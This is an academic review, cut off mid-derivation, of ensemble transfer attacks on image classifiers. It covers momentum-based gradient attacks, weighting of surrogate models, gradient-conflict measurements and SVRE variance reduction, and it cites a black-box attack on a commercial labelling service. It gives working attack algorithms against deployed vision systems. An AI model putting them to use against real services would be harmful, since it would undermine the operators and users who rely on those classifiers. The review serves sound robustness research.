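# Gradient conflict, variance reduction and adaptive weighting in ensemble transfer attacks

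## Transfer attacks with several surrogate models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For image classifiers, the subject here, the change is a faint pattern over the pixels called the perturbation. A person still sees a pug, but the classifier returns another label. A transfer attack produces such images for a classifier whose parameters the attacker cannot see. The attacker computes the perturbation on other classifiers, whose parameters are available, and counts on the hidden one making the same mistake. Since 2016 researchers have often computed the perturbation on several classifiers at once, and there is now a line of work on how best to combine them.

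### Why attackers rely on transfer

An untargeted attack on a classifier $f$ starts from an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and searches for a nearby image $x^{adv}$ with $f(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder. Success rates below are for untargeted attacks unless otherwise noted. "Nearby" normally means that each red, green or blue pixel value changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so $|x^{adv}_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every $i$. The usual limit is $\varepsilon = 16/255$, or 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is about 6% of the range.

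An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels in one backward pass. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to make the correct label less likely, and ten small steps of this kind are nearly always enough to cause a misclassification. A commercial service, however, does not expose its model's gradients. The attacker can submit images and learn from the answers, but this may take a great many submissions, which the operator can charge for or notice. Alternatively, the attacker can work offline on a stand-in, called the surrogate model. The model under attack is called the target model.

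Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried this on Clarifai.com, an image-labelling service. They did not know its architecture or training data, and its labels differed from those of ImageNet, the 1,000-class photo collection that they and most later researchers used. They made 100 targeted images on one surrogate and another 100 on four surrogates together. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the single-surrogate images and 76% of the four-surrogate ones, and labels close to the attacker's chosen one for 2% and 18% respectively. For example, it labelled a pug image with the target "sea lion" as "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close, so the exact figures are approximate, but the gap is wide.

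Attacks transfer because separately trained models have similar decision boundaries. For each of five ImageNet models, Liu and colleagues plotted the region around one photograph in which the model still gave the right label. The outlines nearly coincided, but one model's region had a small hole in it. A perturbation that lands in such a hole fools only that model.

### The attack on one surrogate

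Nearly every method in this literature is a modification of the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM. It starts from $x_0 = x$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}.$$

Here $J$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any pixel change that exceeds the cap $\varepsilon$. With $T$ iterations the usual step is $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, so ten iterations under a cap of 16 give steps of 1.6. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full 1.6, however weakly the loss depends on it.

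I-FGSM is excellent on the surrogate and poor elsewhere. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, ran it on the network Inception v3. It fooled Inception v3 on 100% of images and the related Inception v4 on 22.8%, fewer than the 28.2% that a single large step achieved. Running more iterations made transfer worse. Their explanation was overfitting: the iterations greedily climb into peaks of the loss that exist only in the surrogate. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

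$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}.$$

Dividing by the $L_1$ norm (the sum of absolute values over all pixels) puts gradients from different iterations on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ is usually 1, which gives all past gradients equal weight.

In this example, one pixel value starts at 120, $\alpha = 1.6$, $\mu = 1$ and, for simplicity, both attacks compute the same four gradients. The absolute values of the normalised entries sum to 1 across about 150,000 pixel values, so the table gives the entries in millionths.

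| Iteration | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM pixel | Running sum $g$ | MI-FGSM pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 120.0 | 0 | 120.0 |
| 1 | +9 | 121.6 | +9 | 121.6 |
| 2 | +4 | 123.2 | +13 | 123.2 |
| 3 | −6 | 121.6 | +7 | 124.8 |
| 4 | +3 | 123.2 | +10 | 126.4 |

At the third iteration, the gradient changes sign. I-FGSM undoes a step, but MI-FGSM's running sum stays positive, so it keeps increasing the value. Both attacks limit the value to between 104 and 136. In the Inception test, momentum raised success on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% without reducing success on the surrogate, and MI-FGSM has since been the usual base for ensemble attacks.

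### The equal-weight ensemble

Liu and colleagues hypothesized that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. The simplest way to use this idea is to give each of the $K$ surrogate models weight $1/K$ at every iteration and otherwise attack as with a single model. This equal-weight ensemble, which many papers label "Ens", is the standard baseline for later methods.

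An ensemble attack can fuse its surrogates' probabilities, logits or losses. Fusing probabilities averages the models' class probabilities and takes the loss of the mean. Fusing logits averages the raw class scores before the softmax that turns them into probabilities. Fusing losses computes each model's loss separately and averages the results. The ensemble's gradient is the plain mean of the separate gradients, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \nabla_x J_k$, only when losses are fused. Fusing logits multiplies each surrogate's contribution by the error of the averaged prediction rather than by that surrogate's own error.

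Dong and colleagues measured the benefit of using several surrogates by holding out each of four networks in turn and attacking the other three. When they held out Inception v3, MI-FGSM on fused logits fooled it on 87.9% of images, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Fusing probabilities reached 83.3% and fusing losses 81.9%. Fusing logits also did best in the other three hold-out tests, beating fused losses by four to nine points. These gaps are as large as some of the gains that later papers report for new methods, so comparisons between methods that fuse differently are hard to interpret.

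*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that an attack of this kind, which used momentum and fused the surrogates' logits, won both attack tracks of a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. In the untargeted track, seven of its eight surrogates had the same weight, and the eighth had a quarter of that weight.

### Surrogates as training data

Dong and colleagues closed their paper by comparing computing an adversarial example to training a model, an analogy that most later methods take as their starting point. The pixels correspond to the parameters, the surrogates to the training data, the target to the test data, and transfer to generalization. Adding surrogates then helps for the same reason that adding training data does. If the analogy holds, other techniques for training neural networks should also carry over, and Dong and colleagues suggested stochastic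 gradient descent.

If optimizing an adversarial image is treated as training a model, the setup is worrying because it has about 150,000 free parameters (the pixel values) and often only four training examples (the surrogates). Near-perfect success on the surrogates is therefore expected, and is little evidence of success on the target models, which serve as the test data.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the analogy into mathematics. Let $L_E(z)$ be the mean loss of the adversarial example $z$ over the surrogates, and $L_P(z)$ its expected loss over the whole distribution of models from which surrogates and target come. The attacker wants the example $z^*$ with the largest $L_P$ but can only maximise $L_E$, and ends up with some $z$. The shortfall splits into three parts:

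$$L_P(z^*) - L_P(z) = [L_P(z^*) - L_E(z^*)] + [L_E(z^*) - L_E(z)] + [L_E(z) - L_P(z)].$$

If $z$ maximises $L_E$, the middle bracket cannot be positive. Each of the other two brackets is at most the largest gap between $L_E$ and $L_P$ at any point, so the shortfall is at most twice that gap. This has the form of a standard generalization bound, with the roles of models and data exchanged. An ensemble attack can fall short because the pool represents other models badly, or because ten sign steps fail to find the maximum of $L_E$, in which case the middle bracket can be positive and add to the shortfall. A method that improves the optimisation may still leave the pool unrepresentative.

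The analogy is weakest on independence. Learning theory usually assumes that training examples are drawn independently, but surrogates are not independent, because people train them for the same task and often on the same images. Yao and colleagues therefore add a term for the statistical dependence among the surrogates. Their bound tightens with more models and loosens with more dependence, so adding a fifth ResNet should help less than adding a first vision transformer. In their experiments, on small networks and small images, success rose as the pool grew to 18 models. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the same trend on ImageNet-scale classifiers. It also reports that success varies a lot with the choice of models when the pool is small, which matters for pools of four.

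Tests of transfer attacks also usually assume that surrogates and target come from one distribution. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) point out that surrogate and target shared both training images and labels in almost every earlier attack they list. A real attacker may know neither. Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from the web, trained surrogates on a cleaned subset, and attacked ordinary ImageNet classifiers. With surrogates trained on only two classes, target accuracy fell by 11 to 21% on average. Those numbers are not directly comparable with the success rates above, because a generator network made the perturbations and two-class surrogates are a severe handicap. Still, the objection seems right. The usual test probably overstates how well every transfer attack works, although the Clarifai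 result suggests that attacks can still transfer outside that test.

### The usual test and its averages

A 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sets out what has become common practice. The attacker perturbs 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible set, with a cap of 16/255, a step of 1.6/255 and 10 iterations. The score is the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that a model misclassifies:

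$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big).$$

This formula also counts images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all their models classified correctly. In the benchmark, an adversarially trained model (one trained on perturbed images to resist them) misclassifies about 40% of images under the weakest attacks and under many much stronger ones. This suggests that the model would misclassify a good part of that 40% even without an attack.

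The benchmark tests ensemble attacks with four convolutional networks as surrogates. It reports success rates on those same four networks, four vision transformers and five defended models, along with the average over all 13. The next table breaks down that average for the equal-weight ensemble and for SMER, a method that computes each step from a single surrogate.

| Mean success rate (%) | Equal-weight ensemble | SMER |
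|---|---|---|
| 4 surrogates | 99.7 | 96.0 |
| 4 vision transformers | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| 5 defended models | 50.4 | 48.7 |
| All 13 | 66.8 | 65.3 |

Only success on models outside the surrogate pool measures transfer. SMER trails by 1.5 points on the average over all 13 models, but most of that gap comes from the surrogates, which the attacker already holds and has no need to fool. Without them it trails by about half a point, and on the transformers alone it is slightly ahead. None of these gaps is large enough to settle which method transfers better, although the overall average suggests that SMER transfers less well. Including the surrogates can also hide a real difference, because two attacks that both score near 100% on four of the 13 models will look more alike on average than they are on the other nine.

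### Gradient evaluations and queries

One resource an ensemble attack uses is computation on the attacker's own machines, measured in gradient evaluations. A gradient evaluation is one forward and backward pass of one image through one surrogate. The equal-weight ensemble with four surrogates and ten iterations needs 40 per image. Many competing attacks need several times more, often because they make trial updates inside each iteration, so two attacks that both run ten iterations can use very different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this overhead explicitly.

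Attacks may also require queries, each of which submits an image to the target to read its output. A pure transfer attack makes no queries while it computes the perturbation, but some ensemble attacks use the target's outputs to adjust the weights of the surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) allows up to 50 queries per image and reports almost perfect targeted success within that limit, using a pool of 20 surrogates. The value of such queries is disputed. Brau (2025), in *TransferBench*, found that refining an attack with them brought little or no benefit.

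Gradient evaluations and target queries are easy to confuse because papers do not use the terms consistently. In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) report that the equal-weight ensemble uses "4 queries of the model" per iteration. These are passes through the attacker's own four surrogates, and none go to the target. An attacker can run more gradient evaluations by using more computing time, but the target's operator can cut off queries altogether.

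## How surrogate gradients disagree

With fused losses, the equal-weight ensemble steps along the mean of its surrogates' gradients. Most attempts to improve on it start from the claim that those gradients disagree. Researchers use "disagree" to mean that one gradient is much longer than another, that the two point in different directions, or that a step along one may undo progress made along the other. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and the published measurements mostly concern direction.

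### Length, direction and conflict

Let $g_k = \nabla_x J_k(x, y)$ be the gradient of surrogate $k$'s loss with respect to the image. A small change $d$ to the image changes that loss by about the inner product $\langle g_k, d\rangle$. The goal of an untargeted attack is to choose $d$ so that this product is positive for every surrogate.

Two gradients differ in length when the ratio $\|g_1\| / \|g_2\|$ is far from 1. They differ in direction when their cosine

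$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{\langle g_1, g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

is below 1. They conflict when $\langle g_1, g_2\rangle < 0$, so that a small step along one lowers the other's loss. The table gives an example of each for an image with only two pixel values. The last two columns show the approximate change in the two losses for a step along the mean and for a sign step of size 1.

| Disagreement | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | Cosine | Mean | Along the mean | Sign step |
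|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (8, −4) | (1, 2) | 0 | (4.5, −1) | +40, +2.5 | +12, −1 |
| Direction | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.6 | (2, 2) | +8, +8 | +4, +4 |
| Conflict | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | −0.8 | (0, 1) | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |

In the length example, the gradients are at right angles, so they do not conflict. But $g_1$ is four times as long as $g_2$ and dominates the mean, so the sign step lowers the second surrogate's loss. Dividing $g_1$ by four before averaging changes the sign step to (+1, +1), which raises the losses by 4 and 3. In the conflict example, a step along $g_1$ alone would lower the second loss by 8. Averaging cancels the opposing parts of the gradients and keeps the small part they share, so both losses still rise, though slowly.

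Cross-entropy makes gradients of unequal length likely. A surrogate's gradient contains the factor $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for a surrogate that still gives the correct label 99% probability, and close to 1 for one that is already fooled. The mean therefore tends to give more weight to surrogates that are already fooled or close to it. The normalisation in MI-FGSM does not correct this, because it rescales the gradient after averaging.

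The gradients' lengths also determine how much harm a conflict does. A step along the mean of two conflicting gradients lowers the first loss only if the second gradient is more than $1/|\cos|$ times as long as the first. This threshold is 1.25 at a cosine of −0.8 and 20 at −0.05. Across a whole pool of $K$ surrogates, the average pairwise cosine cannot fall below $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1/3 for four surrogates.

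### Two cosine matrices

Xiong and colleagues, who introduced the variance-reduction attack SVRE, illustrated the problem by computing the cosine similarities between the gradients of four convolutional networks (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet) on one sampled image. They called the values "extremely low".

They also replaced each gradient by its signs before comparing. The cosine of two sign vectors is $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the share of pixel values on which the signs agree, so a cosine of zero means agreement on half of them. Comparing signs makes sense for an attack that takes sign steps, but it gives a pixel value that barely affects the loss as much weight as one that affects it strongly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) objects even to cosines of raw gradients, because they treat every pixel as active although robust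 classifiers ignore many pixels. The objection seems to apply more strongly to sign vectors, since a raw cosine gives little weight to entries near zero.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) published a second matrix, which also covers vision transformers, in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They found higher cosines between similar architectures than between convolutional networks and transformers, but do not state how many images they used. They also write that surrogate gradients sometimes point against each other, but a low cosine alone does not show such conflict.

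An average near zero could come from gradients that are unrelated on every image, or from gradients that agree on half the images and conflict on the rest. Neither paper reports how often the inner product is negative. Counting this would take little compute. With four surrogates and the usual 1,000 images, it takes 4,000 gradient evaluations, as many as the equal-weight ensemble uses to attack 100 images.

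### Low cosine and high dimension

Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and the cosine of two random directions in that space has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.003. A cosine near zero therefore means that two gradients are unrelated, not that they conflict. Opposed gradients would have a clearly negative cosine, and even −0.05 would be about 20 standard deviations below the mean for random directions.

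By the same standard, a small positive cosine is substantial agreement, and it can be enough for transfer. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 16/255 has a Euclidean length of about 24. If its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.05, it raises the target's loss as much as a step of length 1.2 along that gradient would. This first-order estimate ignores how the gradient changes over such a distance, but it shows why attacks can transfer even when cosines are "extremely low".

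Unrelated gradients slow an attack down. If $K$ gradients have equal length and are mutually orthogonal, their mean has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each. With four surrogates, a step along the mean raises each loss half as fast as a step of the same length along that surrogate's own gradient. All four losses still rise, so there is no conflict to remove.

The calculation is different for methods that compare gradients pixel by pixel, such as Chen and colleagues' AdaEA attack. A pixel has only three colour values, and in three dimensions the cosine of two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so half of all pixels would appear to conflict even if the two gradients were unrelated.

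The average gradient cosine between models is sometimes negative. *FlyHack* (2026) studies vision models built on the wiring of the fly brain and compares them with six ordinary convolutional networks, two random seeds at each of three sizes. Convolutional networks of the same size had a mean gradient cosine of −0.08, yet half of the perturbations transferred between them under a fixed limit on perturbation size. The fly models had a mean cosine of 0.14 and 61% transfer. When the perturbations were instead scaled to the smallest size that worked on each source model, transfer was higher between the convolutional networks (29%) than between the fly models (15%). The −0.08 average is fragile because it comes from only three pairs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a negative cosine prevents transfer.

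*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which attacks classifiers of radar signals, offers a more direct test. It tracks the cosine similarity between a ResNet-18 surrogate's gradients and those of three target models during two attacks. VMI-FGSM, a variant of the momentum attack, had the higher similarity in nearly all later iterations, but the paper's own attack fooled the targets more often. Radar signals differ greatly from photographs, and the researchers had an interest in their own attack doing better. Still, the result suggests that raising gradient similarity alone does not reliably improve transfer.

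### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

The most careful theory of gradient similarity comes from a defence paper, *TRS* (2021), whose purpose is to train ensembles between which attacks do not transfer. It bounds the probability that a targeted perturbation made on model $F$ also fools model $G$. The bounds depend on gradient similarity and on smoothness. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta r$. The lower bound has the form

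$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - \underline{S}},$$

where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all images and labels, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the models separately. More similar gradients raise this floor, and rougher models weaken it. The upper bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1 + \overline{S})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

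Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, $B$ caps the length of the gradients, $\epsilon$ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation and $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine. The bound applies only when $\epsilon$ is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because the best single perturbation against two models points midway between their gradients. The bracket equals 2 when the gradients are identical, 1.71 when they are perpendicular, and 1 when they are opposed. Going from identical to perpendicular gradients therefore gives the defender less than a third of the benefit of full opposition, which is another reason to distinguish low cosine similarity from conflict.

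Orthogonal gradients do not guarantee low transfer either. If two decision boundaries are jagged enough, they can run arbitrarily close together while the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. A training experiment in the paper supports this only indirectly, because its attack had full access to the model and did not rely on transfer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, an ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity classified 0% of images correctly under 50 steps of this attack. Training also for smoothness in a neighbourhood of each image raised accuracy to 50.5%.

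The bounds are also hard to apply to the measured matrices. They use the lowest and highest cosines over all inputs, so a single unusual image can determine a bound, whereas the matrices cover one image or an unstated number of images. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) adapts the lower bound for an attacker who can choose the surrogate but not the target. In that version, the bound rises if the surrogate is smoother or its gradients are closer to the target's.

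Some similarity measures don't distinguish conflicting gradients from aligned ones. When *TRS* trains its ensembles, it penalises the absolute value of the cosine, because minimising the plain cosine would produce contradictory models with exactly opposed gradients. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that passes images through different filters, uses the squared cosine and treats low values as a sign of low transfer. Cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both square to 0.25, although a step along the first model's gradient raises the second model's loss when the cosine is 0.5 and lowers it when the cosine is −0.5.

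### Noise or resource

Xiong and colleagues argue that the spread of the surrogates' gradients around their mean should be suppressed. They say that each surrogate's gradients move the image along a different path, and that a plain average ignores how far these paths diverge, so the attack ends in a poor local optimum that fits the particular ensemble. A steadier direction, they argue, should generalise better. Chen and colleagues share this view and try to synchronise the surrogates' directions. Later authors have largely adopted the same vocabulary. Wang and colleagues describe AdaEA as reducing conflicts between surrogates, and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) describes the work that followed simple averaging as trying to reduce discrepancies and adjust weights.

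Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite position in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*. They argue that forcing the surrogates towards a common direction discards what each one contributes, and that this does the most harm when the target has a different architecture. Their attack, SMER, takes each trial step from a single surrogate and does not try to reduce the differences between them.

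The test results do not consistently support either side. Tang and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates. Compared with the equal-weight ensemble, SVRE raised average success on convolutional targets from 81.8% to 85.4% and lowered it on transformers from 78.5% to 74.8%. Yao and colleagues, who had no competing attack to promote, saw a similar pattern with a different pool of three surrogates. SVRE gained about two points on the convolutional MobileNetV2 and lost about five on the transformer ViT-B/16. These results fit the claim that suppressing disagreement reduces transfer across architectures. But when Chen and colleagues added only their disagreement filter to the equal-weight ensemble on CIFAR-10, success doubled on transformers, from 24% to 48%, and rose on convolutional networks from 30% to 38%.

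If two methods meant to reduce disagreement move success on transformers in opposite directions, reduced disagreement probably does not explain their results. It is also unclear whether they reduce it. Tang and colleagues compared the gradient each method used at each iteration with the average gradient of the whole pool. The discrepancy rose throughout the attack for both SVRE and AdaEA, while SMER's fell at first and then rose far more steeply. The measure is the reciprocal of the cosine, which exaggerates changes near zero (a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles it). The size of the increases therefore means little, but their direction still casts some doubt on the idea that these methods work by suppressing disagreement.

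Yao and colleagues approach the dispute through theory. For squared-error loss and labels of +1 or −1, they split the shortfall of an adversarial example $z$, relative to the best possible example $z^*$, as follows:

$$L_P(z^*) - L_P(z) = L_P(z^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

Here $f$ is a model's prediction on the adversarial example and $\bar f$ is its mean over the distribution of models. Both terms reduce the shortfall, so more diversity is better at a given vulnerability. They recommend diverse surrogates but also say that methods that reduce diversity can have merit, because such methods may gain more in vulnerability than they lose in diversity.

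This does less to settle the argument than it seems to, because the diversity term is the variance of predictions on the finished image, while Xiong, Chen and Tang are arguing about gradients during the attack. Yao and colleagues suggest that the two are connected but leave this for future work. The term was also small in their experiments, at roughly a tenth of the loss as the attack progressed and, on CIFAR-10, about a hundredth of the vulnerability as they added models.

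A higher loss can also come with a lower success rate. Suppose the correct label is +1 and every model predicts −0.5. All of them are fooled, and the average squared error is 2.25. Now suppose half the models predict −1.2 and half predict +0.2. The mean prediction is still −0.5, and the added diversity raises the error to 2.74. But half the models now classify the image correctly, so the diversity has halved the success rate, which is the measure researchers report.

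### Choosing surrogates that disagree

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate the choice of surrogates from the way an attack combines them. An attacker can pick models with dissimilar gradients to cover more kinds of target, and still try to keep those gradients from cancelling. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do both in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack computes a surface pattern that hides a vehicle from object detectors, the networks that locate objects in an image.

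They average the gradient cosine between every pair of candidate detectors over a sample of images, and start with the least similar pair. They then find each remaining candidate's highest cosine with any detector already chosen, and add the candidate with the lowest value. Given two chosen detectors, they would add a candidate with cosines of 0.10 and 0.12 over one with 0.02 and 0.30, because the latter is more similar to one of the chosen detectors. The procedure selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, a mixture of convolutional and transformer designs.

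Their comparison of pools supports the idea. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two closely related detectors, did far worse as a pair than pairs that included YOLOv3, Swin-T or ViTDet. Results improved steadily from two surrogates to four, but a fifth, RTMDet, added almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to the overlap between its gradients and those already covered. Because the dissimilar pairs also mixed architectures, the experiment cannot show that gradient cosine is a better guide than choosing models of different types. Testing that would require pairs with the same mix of architectures but different cosines.

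Ensembles benefit from dissimilar surrogates, but similarity to the target still matters. In single-surrogate attacks, Swin-T transferred better to convolutional detectors than YOLOv3 did, even though YOLOv3 is convolutional. Swin-T's gradients had higher cosine similarity to those detectors' gradients, which fits the lower bound in *TRS*. A good pool may therefore consist of models that differ from one another while each is similar to some of the likely targets.

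Liu, Wang and colleagues also warn that surrogates can be too dissimilar, because strongly divergent gradients conflict. They support this with an earlier attack that adds its surrogates' losses with equal weight. When they ran it on very different detectors, it transferred less well than a rival attack computed on a single model. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers' own selection procedure still has no lower limit on the cosine, so it would select a detector with a cosine of −0.5 over one with a cosine of zero. It leaves any conflict to the step that combines the gradients.

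## Variance reduction across surrogate models

Most ensemble attacks keep the surrogate pool fixed and change how they combine its gradients. One of the first was the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE), which Xiong and colleagues presented at CVPR 2022. SVRE replaces the single averaged gradient of each iteration with a loop of trial steps on randomly drawn surrogates. They adapted it from SVRG, an optimizer that reduces the noise that random sampling adds to model training. An attack that averages the gradients of all its surrogates does no random sampling, so it isn't obvious what noise SVRE has to remove.

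### SVRG, the optimizer behind the attack

Training a model means minimising an average of losses, $P(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \psi_i(w)$, where $w$ holds the parameters and $\psi_i$ is the loss on training example $i$. Gradient descent computes all $n$ gradients for every update. Stochastic gradient descent draws one example at random and uses only its gradient, which takes $1/n$ of the computation. The sampled gradient equals the full gradient on average, but individual samples vary around it, and this variance does not fade as the parameters approach a minimum. The step size therefore has to shrink towards zero, which slows training.

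In 2013, Johnson and Zhang, in *Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, kept the cheap draws but corrected them. At intervals, SVRG stores a copy $\tilde w$ of the parameters, called the snapshot, and computes the full gradient $\nabla P(\tilde w)$ there. Each later update draws an example $i$ and steps against

$$\nabla\psi_i(w) - \big[\nabla\psi_i(\tilde w) - \nabla P(\tilde w)\big].$$

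The bracket is the error of example $i$'s gradient at the snapshot, where the full gradient is known. Subtracting it reduces variance if the error at $w$ is about the same. The brackets average to zero over all examples, so the mean of the corrected gradient is still the full gradient $\nabla P(w)$. If $w$ and $\tilde w$ converge to the same minimum, the corrected gradient goes to zero for every example, and the step size can stay constant.

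Johnson and Zhang prove that SVRG converges quickly when every $\psi_i$ is smooth and convex and their average is strongly convex. In their example, SVRG needs on the order of $n$ gradient computations, while gradient descent needs $n^2$. This saves a lot of computation with a million training examples, but not with four surrogates. With the step size from their example, the bound requires about $50n$ corrected steps to halve the gap to the minimum loss. For $n = 4$ that is 200 steps, while gradient descent on the same problem would need about three full gradients.

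### When the correction adds noise

SVRG is a case of a general technique called control variates. For one coordinate of the gradient, let $X$ be the random draw's value at the current point and $Y$ the same draw's value at the snapshot. The corrected value $X - Y + \mathbb{E}[Y]$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y).$$

The variance after the correction is below $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ only if the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ exceeds half of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correction doubles the variance.

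*On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* (Defazio and Bottou, 2018) measured how SVRG changes gradient variance while training image classifiers. On LeNet, a small early network, SVRG cut the variance by a factor of two to four in the initial phase. On a 110-layer ResNet and a large DenseNet, it raised the variance for most of each pass through the data until the step size was first reduced at pass 150. The corrected gradients were already noisier than uncorrected stochastic gradients 11% of the way into a pass. The DenseNet's stored gradients went out of date because its parameters moved away from the snapshot, where those gradients were computed, much faster than LeNet's did. Its gradients did not change faster per unit of distance.

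A weaker correction can help. *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the correction by a coefficient $c$ and derives the value that minimises the variance, $c^* = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The measured $c^*$ stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to about 0.6 for a two-layer network and 0.4 for a four-layer one. On ImageNet, standard SVRG raised the final training loss of the transformer ViT-B from 2.82 to 3.31, while SVRG with a coefficient that decayed to zero reached 2.81. SVRE uses the full correction, $c = 1$.

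### SVRE line by line

Xiong and colleagues adapted SVRG by analogy with training, so the attack samples surrogate models instead of training examples and maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it. When SVRE is built on MI-FGSM, one outer iteration starts from the current image $x_t$ and runs as follows.

1. Compute the ensemble gradient $g^{ens}_t$, the gradient of the pool's fused loss at $x_t$.
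2. Copy the image to a trial image, $\tilde x_0 = x_t$, and set the inner momentum $\tilde G_0$ to zero.
3. Draw a surrogate $k$ at random and compute the corrected gradient $\tilde g_m = \nabla_x J_k(\tilde x_m, y) - \big(\nabla_x J_k(x_t, y) - g^{ens}_t\big)$.
4. Add it to the inner momentum, $\tilde G_{m+1} = \mu_2 \tilde G_m + \tilde g_m$, and move the trial image by a sign step, $\tilde x_{m+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\{\tilde x_m + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde G_{m+1})\}$.
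5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loop has made $M$ trial steps.
6. Discard the trial images. Add the final inner momentum to the outer one, $G_{t+1} = \mu_1 G_t + \tilde G_M$, and move the real image, $x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G_{t+1})\}$.

By default, $M$ is four times the number of surrogates, which gives 16 for a pool of four. The inner step $\beta$ equals the outer step, 1.6, and both decay factors are 1.

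The published algorithm divides the ensemble gradient by $K$ in step 1, although the fused loss is already an average. This is probably a mistake, since with four surrogates the extra division would shrink $g^{ens}_t$ to a quarter of its size and unbalance the correction. The derivation below omits the extra factor. The algorithm also omits MI-FGSM's normalisation, so iterations with larger gradients contribute more to the momentum.

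In the first trial step, $\tilde x_0$ and $x_t$ are the same image, so the drawn surrogate's two gradients cancel and the corrected gradient equals $g^{ens}_t$ whichever surrogate is drawn. With $M = 1$, SVRE would therefore be the equal-weight ensemble apart from the missing normalisation.

### Mean and variance of the corrected gradient

Write $g_k(x)$ for surrogate $k$'s gradient at image $x$ and $\bar g(x)$ for the mean over the pool. If the attack fuses losses, $g^{ens}_t = \bar g(x_t)$. Averaging the corrected gradient at a trial image $\tilde x$ over the random choice of $k$ gives

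$$\mathbb{E}_k[\tilde g] = \bar g(\tilde x) - \bar g(x_t) + \bar g(x_t) = \bar g(\tilde x).$$

The corrected gradient is thus an unbiased estimate of the equal-weight ensemble's gradient at the trial image. For the variance, let $d_k = g_k(\tilde x) - g_k(x_t)$ be the change in surrogate $k$'s gradient between the two images, and $\bar d$ the mean change. Then $\tilde g = d_k + \bar g(x_t)$. Only $d_k$ depends on the draw, so

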